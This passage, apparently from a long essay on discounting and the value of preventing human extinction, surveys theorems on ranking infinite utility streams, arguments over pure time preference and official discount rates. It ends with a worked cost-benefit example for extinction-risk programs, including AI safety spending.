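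In 2003, the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed, without assuming continuity, that no function that gives each future a real number can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends this result by proving that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking ranking. Ord's totals are not real numbers, so they don't contradict these results.

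Complete rankings with both properties do exist, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980. But his proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that a set exists without showing how to construct it. Zame shows that this reliance is unavoidable. He considers futures in which each generation's utility can be any number from zero to one, and complete, transitive rankings that satisfy finite anonymity and weak Pareto. He proves three things about them:

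- No such ranking is measurable, meaning that the set of pairs in which one future is at least as good as the other has no well-defined size.
- The standard axioms of set theory, with a weaker axiom of choice that suffices for almost all of economics, neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists.
- Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove that any ranking definable by a formula is one of them.

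Zame also claimed that any strict ranking with finite anonymity leaves almost all pairs of futures unranked. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction under the same title, disprove this by giving a ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto and strictly ranks almost every pair. The error doesn't affect Zame's other three results.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion when each generation's utility can only be zero or one. If a complete, transitive ranking satisfies finite anonymity and intermediate Pareto, then a non-Ramsey set exists. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has an infinite subset in the collection and another outside it. Mathematicians cannot construct one explicitly, so any transitive ranking that satisfies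 finite anonymity and intermediate Pareto must either leave some pairs unranked or have no explicit description.

*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) cites a proof that a real-valued measure can combine anonymity with a weaker Pareto condition, which counts only gains reaching almost all generations, but only if the number of possible utility levels is finite. That doesn't help with the 1% program, where welfare keeps rising to new levels.

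These theorems rule out an explicit method that ranks every conceivable pair of futures, but they matter less for particular choices. Evaluating the 1% program requires only one comparison, and the program's running total settles it. Overtaking leaves some pairs of futures unranked, hyperreal sums give up real-valued totals, and discounting gives up equal treatment of generations.

Finite anonymity doesn't remove every advantage of earlier welfare, either. Lauwers notes that a ranking based on running totals places one unit of welfare now above the stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, even though both add up to one. Similarly, under Ord's method, putting a year with no welfare in front of the stream 1, 2, 3, … makes it worse by ω. He argues that this is unavoidable because the new stream, 0, 1, 2, …, is the original with one unit taken from every year, which is worse under any Pareto condition.

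### Small risks and infinite stakes

If the expected value of the future is infinite, any lasting cut in extinction risk outweighs any finite loss. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of immediate extinction by one in a trillion, but people must give up everything they would otherwise enjoy over the next century. If a year of life is always worth six units and survivors face no further extinction risk, the loss is about 600 units. The measure's cumulative expected gain exceeds that loss after about 100 trillion years, so the measure ranks higher than doing nothing under the overtaking criterion.

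The 1% program differs because its cost also lasts forever, so it could fail when growth stopped early even though it protected an infinite future. A planner can still choose between safety measures, since a cut of 0.2 percentage points is worth exactly twice as much as a cut of 0.1.

Philosophers call this kind of conclusion fanaticism, and Ord accepts that his theory leads to it. He replies that similar problems arise when the stakes are finite but very large. His best guess is that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand. It might be better for the present generation to sacrifice a great deal for a small gain to every later one, but still permissible to refuse. That would excuse a government that refused to make the sacrifice, but a government that wanted to do the best it could would still face the extreme recommendation.

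The recommendation depends on the chance that humanity lasts forever. If survivors faced a known extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, the one-in-a-trillion cut would be worth about a fifth of a second of consumption per person, but even a tiny chance of permanent safety makes such values infinite again. An analyst who compares undiscounted policies should therefore report both which one wins and when each one moves ahead. A planner might reasonably trust a forecast that covers the 50 years the 1% program needs to move ahead at θ = 2, but nobody can make a useful forecast for the next 100 trillion years.

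## Choosing a rate of pure time preference

A planner with no pure time preference can still rank most policies, even when the policies' total welfare is infinite. Whether ρ should be zero is therefore mainly an ethical question. The answer matters because lowering ρ from 1% to 0.1% in the earlier estimates made the loss from extinction at least ten times as large.

### The case for zero

The argument for a zero rate has three premises:

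- The same amount of welfare matters equally, whoever has it.
- The date at which a person lives is not in itself a reason to give their welfare less weight.
- Everything else that changes over time, such as wealth or the chance of survival, has its own place in the calculation.

If all of these are true, ρ has nothing left to measure.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from a universal point of view, the time at which people exist can't affect the value of their happiness. His one exception was for uncertainty about how an action will affect later people and whether they will exist at all. Survival probabilities now account for that uncertainty. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments indefensible and attributed it to a "weakness of the imagination."

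The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit focused on the third premise in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argued that each of the usual reasons for discounting concerns something only roughly correlated with time. For instance, forecasts about the distant future are often wrong, but that is a reason to give a predicted harm a low probability, not a reason to care less about it if it happens. They also asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert.

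Even modest rates have odd results over long periods. *The discount rate is not zero* calculates that at 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now weighs less than a third as much as one person's today. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that at 5%, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people now alive. This objection is much weaker against a very low rate, since at 0.1% one life today is worth about 1.65 lives 500 years from now.

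The argument for zero also doesn't settle whether it is bad if later people never exist. A planner can accept the argument and still hold the strict person-affecting view, so setting ρ to zero doesn't commit the planner to counting the whole future as part of the loss.

### Koopmans and the missing best plan

The economist Tjalling Koopmans worried that a planner who treats all dates equally may find that no best plan exists. He did not argue that later people matter less. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he showed that a few requirements on rankings of endless futures, including a form of continuity, together imply some preference for earlier welfare. Ord cites this article for one of the standard motives for pure time preference, keeping totals finite.

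With a ρ of zero, there may be no best plan. Suppose humanity will last forever and has a fixed stock of 100 units of goods, with no way to produce more. Moving a little from a richer year to a poorer one is an improvement, so a best plan would have to give every year the same amount. But the only equal share of 100 units over endless years is zero, which is the worst possible plan. With log utility and a ρ of 1%, there is a best plan, which is to consume 1% of the remaining stock each year, starting with one unit.

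An extinction hazard solves the problem equally well. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, a planner with no time preference should consume 0.1% of what remains each year. Koopmans's argument therefore applies only to a planner who thinks humanity might last forever or that the hazard is too low to offset growth.

Ord argues more generally that infinite totals are a technical problem with technical solutions, and that it would be rash to change how we rank finite cases to avoid them. Suppose a government can save either 90 people today or 180 people in 2100. Both numbers are finite, but a planner who adopted a ρ of 1% to make some distant integral converge would save the 90.

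This seems right about rankings, but it doesn't fully answer Koopmans. Ord's hyperreal sums can compare any two ways of using up the 100 units, but there is still no best one. A planner choosing from an unlimited range of plans would have to settle for one that was good enough. Most decisions about AI risk are between a few options, though, so ranking them is enough to find the best one.

### How much the present would have to save

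The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted equal treatment of generations as a reasonable ethical principle. But in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), he argued that it requires more of the present generation than anyone could fairly ask.

The result comes from an economy where output is proportional to capital. Each unit of capital produces a units of output a year, and whatever people save becomes new capital. If they save a share s of output, then capital, output and consumption all grow at the rate

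g = s · a.

An extra unit of saving earns a return of a, so this is also the interest rate. Under the best plan, the interest rate has to satisfy the Ramsey rule:

a = ρ + θ · s · a.

Solving for the saving share gives

s = (1 − ρ/a) / θ,

and if ρ is zero,

s = 1/θ.

The return on capital no longer appears in the formula, so with θ = 1.5, people should save two thirds of their output however productive capital is. The next table uses a return of 5%.

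| θ | Saving at ρ = 0 | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 64% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The world now saves roughly a quarter of its output. Raising that to two thirds would cut present consumption by more than half, for the benefit of people who will be richer anyway. When θ is one and ρ is zero, the formula gives a saving rate of 100 percent, so people would never consume, and Koopmans's problem arises again.

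Nordhaus made a similar complaint about the Stern Review in 2007. He imagined a flaw in the climate that would reduce each year's consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in two centuries. With Stern's values of ρ and θ, removing the flaw would be worth 56% of a year's consumption today. At ρ = 1%, it would be worth about 1.3%.

One reply to Arrow is that the economy he models is unusual. In most growth models, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last because the number of workers is limited. Suppose capital earns a third of all income and loses 5% of its value a year, while technology raises consumption by 2% a year. With θ = 1.5, the best long-run saving rate is 29% of income at ρ = 0 and 26% at ρ = 1%. Neither rate is unreasonably high, and time preference hardly affects the result.

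However, advanced AI could make Arrow's assumption more realistic. If computers and robots could do all the work, people could expand output by building more of them, and output would be roughly proportional to capital. A ρ of 1% would then do little to prevent very high saving. At a 20% return and θ = 1.5, it lowers the saving share only from 67% to 63%.

Cowen and Parfit have a better reply. If no generation should have to sacrifice more than a certain amount, the planner should limit the sacrifice directly. A discount rate is a poor way to do this because it also changes choices that require no sacrifice. Suppose a government must store dangerous waste at one of two sites that cost the same. One will leak soon and kill 100 people, while the other will leak in a century and kill 150. At ρ = 1%, those 150 deaths weigh as much as 55 today, so the government would choose the site that kills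 more people, even though the other costs no more.

Nordhaus's example is also less strange than it looks. Stern's 0.1% represents a yearly chance of extinction, so the flaw would affect people for an expected 820 years or so, allowing for the chance that humanity dies out before it starts. Losing 0.1% of consumption in each of those years adds up to about 82% of one year's consumption. The example is a good objection only for someone who already doubts that those later years should count in full.

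### Interest rates as evidence

Nordhaus also thinks economists should choose values of ρ and θ that together match the returns people earn on investments, rather than choose ρ by ethical argument. His reason is that a lower discount rate can favor projects that return less than ordinary investments. If capital earns 5% a year, a dollar invested now grows to $131 in a century. A government that discounts at Stern's 1.4% would instead spend that dollar on a climate project that saves $5 a century from now, leaving people then $126 worse off than if the government had invested it.

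The comparison is a good reason to consider alternative investments, but it doesn't determine ρ. If growth is 2% and the interest rate is 5%, the Ramsey rule gives a ρ of 3% when θ is 1, 1% when θ is 2, and zero when θ is 2.5. The observed return also depends on the investment. Freeman and Groom put the yield on inflation-protected British government bonds at slightly over 2%. With their values for growth and θ, a riskless rate of 2% implies a ρ of about 0.1%, or about 0.6% with their adjustment for rare economic disasters.

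A deeper difficulty is that interest rates come from people's decisions about their own spending and what they leave to their heirs. Someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next hasn't expressed any view about people in the year 2500, who can't take part in today's markets.

Nordhaus's comparison is weakest when the loss is extinction. A government can compensate later people for a warmer climate by leaving them more capital, but after extinction no one would exist to benefit from that capital, even if each dollar had grown to $131. The return on capital still matters to the cost of a safety program, because the money could have gone to something else that later people would have valued, but it doesn't measure how much their survival is worth.

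### Special obligations to nearer generations

In daily life, most people reject the premise that everyone's welfare matters equally. Parents spend far more on their own children than on strangers' children, and few people think this is wrong. In *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive δ?* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers whether such partiality could justify pure time preference, which he writes as δ. People would then give later generations less weight because they have weaker ties to them, not because those generations live later.

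Kinship is an awkward basis for a family's or a country's discount rate, since most people alive at any given date are strangers to that family or country. Mogensen argues that the difficulties largely disappear for decisions that concern the whole global community, which include decisions about human extinction.

Parfit's main reply was that partiality has a lower limit. We may care less about our great-grandchildren than about our children, but at some point the weight should stop falling, because we owe something even to complete strangers. Under a constant rate the weight keeps falling, so at 1% a year, a person 500 years from now has less than 1% of the weight of a person today. Few people would give so little weight to a stranger living now.

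Suppose the weight falls at 1% a year toward a minimum of 10%, with an extinction hazard of 0.1% and the usual six years of consumption for each year of life. The future is then worth about 1,090 years of consumption, twice the 545 it is worth without the minimum. With no extinction hazard, the total is infinite, because even a tenth of full weight has an infinite sum over an endless future. Partiality with a lower limit therefore reduces the loss from extinction but doesn't make it finite on its own.

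Parfit also thought that kinship doesn't excuse grave harm. A parent may buy a bicycle for their own child instead of medicine for somebody else's, but may not poison a stranger's child to pay for the bicycle. This distinction between failing to help and causing harm may matter more for AI than for asteroids. A generation that neglects asteroid defense fails to help its successors, but one that builds a dangerous AI for its own benefit creates the risk, so partiality is a much weaker excuse.

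### What economists and philosophers recommend

The best-known survey of economists is *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), by Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje. They contacted people who had published on discounting in economics journals, and 180 gave a figure for ρ. The mean was 1.1%, the median 0.5% and the most common answer zero. Answers ranged from zero to 8%, and a minority of high ones pulled the mean above the median.

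The mean, the median and the most common answer all fairly describe what the economists said, but the choice among them greatly changes the estimated loss from extinction. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and there is no growth or other hazard, the future is worth 545 years of consumption at the mean, 1,200 at the median and an infinite amount at the most common answer.

Nesje and the same colleagues later surveyed philosophers. Their main finding is the title of their 2023 article, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The DICE-AI results described earlier fit this finding, since the two groups' values of ρ and θ led to almost the same carbon prices.

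People who agree on climate policy may still disagree about how much preventing extinction is worth. A low ρ with a high θ can give the same discount rate on goods as a high ρ with a low θ, so two people can support the same carbon price while disagreeing about time preference. But θ does little to reduce the value of survival, because a rich person's life is worth at least as much as a poor person's. Two experts who both recommend a 3% rate for goods, one with ρ = 0 and the other with ρ = 1%, would therefore put very different values on preventing extinction.

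Surveys also can't settle whether ρ should be zero. They record the views of people who know the literature, but economists have no special authority on the ethical premises in dispute. Freeman and Groom report that some views of welfare require a zero rate and leave fairness between generations for separate discussion, while others allow a positive rate, though little good evidence supports any particular figure. They say the plausible values for Britain are zero and 0.5%, and recommend 0.5%.

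### Official discount rates

Governments have to use some rate whether or not philosophers agree on one. Britain's headline discount rate is now 3%. HM Treasury updated *The Green Book* on October 28, 2026, to reflect its new approach. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of a review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to reassess the rate every five years.

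The previous rate of 3.5% combined 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for rising incomes and 1% for what the Treasury called catastrophic risk. *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* explains that the 1% covered disruptions unconnected with the project, such as natural disasters, along with a small premium because projects tend to pay off most when incomes are high. It wasn't an estimate of extinction risk, which at 1% a year would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

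Freeman and Groom build their 3% differently, by adding a 1% premium to a riskless rate of 2%. The premium reflects the tendency of projects to do well when the economy does. In their approach, the possibility of disaster lowers the riskless rate instead of raising it. Both treatments make sense because they concern different disasters. Later benefits deserve less weight if a disaster destroys the project or the people who would have used it, but each unit of goods deserves more weight if people survive and are left poor. An AI catastrophe could do either, so an estimate of AI risk has to separate the two cases.

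In January 2025, a US executive order directed the Office of Management and Budget to withdraw its 2023 guidance, which had set a discount rate of 2%, and to reinstate the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guide to analyzing regulations. The 2003 version calls for results at both 3%, which approximates the long-run return on government debt, and 7%, which approximates the average pre-tax return on private capital. Neither rate includes a separate allowance for catastrophe. For rules with important effects on later generations, agencies may also add a calculation at a lower positive rate.

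The table shows how much a loss of goods a century from now counts under each set of rates. Freeman and Groom recommend the schedules in the second and third rows.

| Guidance | Discount rate | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Britain before October 2026 | 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75 | 5% |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 3%, then 2.5% and 2.25% | 8% |
| Freeman and Groom, projects that pay off in disasters | 1.5%, then 1% and 0.75% | 34% |
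| U.S. lower rate | 3% | 5% |
| U.S. higher rate | 7% | 0.1% |

None of these rates is a value of ρ, and Freeman and Groom would not use a standard schedule for extinction. They want an explicit welfare analysis for both the largest projects and the longest ones. They also say that appraisals of projects affecting several generations should show undiscounted benefits for each year, so that people can debate fairness separately.

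They would also stop officials from testing projects at several discount rates, because a government needs a single view of social welfare to compare thousands of roads and hospitals. That is sensible for routine spending, but an estimate of AI risk can change tenfold with ρ, and reporting a single figure would hide that variation.

### Catastrophe policy without the far future

Governments may not need to settle the value of ρ before they act. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes, even if governments give no weight to future generations.

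Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics), they calculate a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. They put an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

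Next they cost a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

- The cut in each American's risk of death is at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
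- Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

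Discounting matters little here because the horizon is so short. Lowering the rate from 7% to 3% raises the benefit by less than half. The weakest assumption is the size of the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to picture many worlds like ours, and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious figures, the package costs more than it is worth if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. AI safety spending, for which they allow up to $10 billion, would pay for itself with a reduction of only 0.0016 percentage points.

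Shulman and Thornley's second claim is that a policy based on what citizens will pay for their own safety could survive elections and would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that counts the loss of all future generations. Longtermists, their term for people whose main concern is humanity's long-term future, might want governments to count that loss. Shulman and Thornley think doing so would justify cutting pensions and medical care, raising taxes on consumption, or paying people to live in sealed underground colonies, all for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would throw out any government that tried it.

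They give two reasons for that last point. First, the best measures for protecting the far future, such as work on AI safety, also save present lives cheaply, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund them anyway. Second, once those measures were in place, further ones would achieve less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization's future. Halving either probability alone lowers the overall risk from 1% to 0.5%. Halving the other as well lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

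Some measures, such as shelters where a small group could survive and rebuild, would do little for people alive today but a lot for future generations. Shulman and Thornley would fund these as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern. An average of $5 per American would provide $1.65 billion a year. They think argument could raise this figure, and cite a survey in which the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider long-term consequences.

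A planner who gives full weight to the future could reply that "almost as much" still leaves a large gap. If ordinary cost-benefit analysis left just 0.1 percentage points of avoidable extinction risk, removing it would be worth six years of world consumption at ρ = 0 with a 0.1% yearly hazard. Shulman and Thornley have a good argument that democratic governments won't pay to remove this remaining risk, but they haven't shown that doing so isn't worth the cost.

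Another difficulty is that future people can't vote. The Australian Treasury lecture calls them unrepresented stakeholders, who can't bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages. A policy based on the present generation's willingness to pay will count their interests only as far as that generation is willing to pay out of moral concern. Shulman and Thornley reply that longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences and try to change them by persuasion. They add that a public commitment to this would make voters less afraid of longtermists.

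The two approaches may also differ more over AI than Shulman and Thornley expect. Their package funds safety research, which helps both present and future people. Decisions about the pace of AI development are different, because Bostrom's case for building advanced AI early is much stronger if only people now alive count. A cost-benefit analysis limited to present people could therefore favor accepting more extinction risk, as well as less spending on safety.

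### One program under four treatments

A worked example shows when the choice of treatment matters. A program costs 1% of one year's world consumption, or about $1 trillion, and lowers the chance of human extinction this year by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Population and consumption stay flat, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The remaining life of the average person now alive is worth 180 years of consumption, the figure Jones uses for Americans.

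The benefit is the cut in risk multiplied by the value that extinction would destroy. The table also gives the benefit of a program that costs the same and cuts the risk by 0.1 points, and the smallest cut in risk that would justify the cost.

| Treatment | What extinction destroys, in years of consumption | Benefit of a 0.001-point cut | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut | Smallest cut worth the cost |
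|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 180 | 0.18% of a year's consumption | 18% | 0.0056 points |
| Everyone, ρ = 1%, no other hazard | 600 | 0.6% | 60% | 0.0017 points |
| Everyone, ρ = 0, yearly hazard of 0.1% | 6,000 | 6% | 600% | 0.00017 points |
| Everyone, ρ = 0, no other hazard | Infinite | Unbounded | Unbounded | Any cut |

The program with the smaller effect fails if only present people count or if ρ = 1%. At ρ = 0, it passes comfortably if the hazard is included, and would pass whatever its cost if the hazard is left out. The program with the larger effect passes under all four treatments, with a benefit at least 18 times its cost, so a government could adopt it without taking a position on future generations.

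With no other hazard, the weaker program passes only if ρ is below 0.6%. It therefore fails at the mean value from the survey of economists and passes at the median. Adding the 0.1% hazard to the median puts it exactly at the threshold. Economic growth matters less. With log utility and 2% growth, the benefit at ρ = 1% rises from 0.6% to 0.8%, which is still too small for the program to pass.

The background hazard matters as much as ρ. *The discount rate is not zero* assumes a long-run hazard of 0.01% a year, with higher risk over the next two centuries, and estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years on average. The weaker program's benefit would then be about 49% of a year's consumption instead of 6%. A commenter on the essay thinks civilization has a more than 50% chance of reaching a state where the hazard approaches zero, partly because aligned AI could block other threats.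 On that view, the future is long enough for the program to pass easily.

The program's effect may be even more uncertain than ρ. The first three treatments differ by a factor of 33, from 180 years of consumption to 6,000, while the two programs differ by a factor of 100 in how much they reduce the risk. Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of extinction, let alone 0.001. Better evidence about what safety measures achieve could settle more decisions than agreement on ρ would.

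A modeler should therefore report at least these choices separately:

- whose lives count, and in particular whether the loss includes people who would never be born
- the rate of pure time preference
- the extinction hazard from other causes, how it changes over time, and whether the program affects it
- the value of a year of life, and how growth and θ change that value
- the reduction in risk, with a range

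Different assumptions about whose welfare counts and how heavily to discount it can give the same estimate. A modeler who counts only people now alive puts the loss from a catastrophe this year at 180 years of consumption, and so does one who counts everybody at a ρ of 3.3%. They nearly agree about a catastrophe in ten years. But the first modeler gives practically no weight to a catastrophe a century away, because almost nobody now alive would be there to suffer it, while the second still gives it about 4% of the weight of one today.
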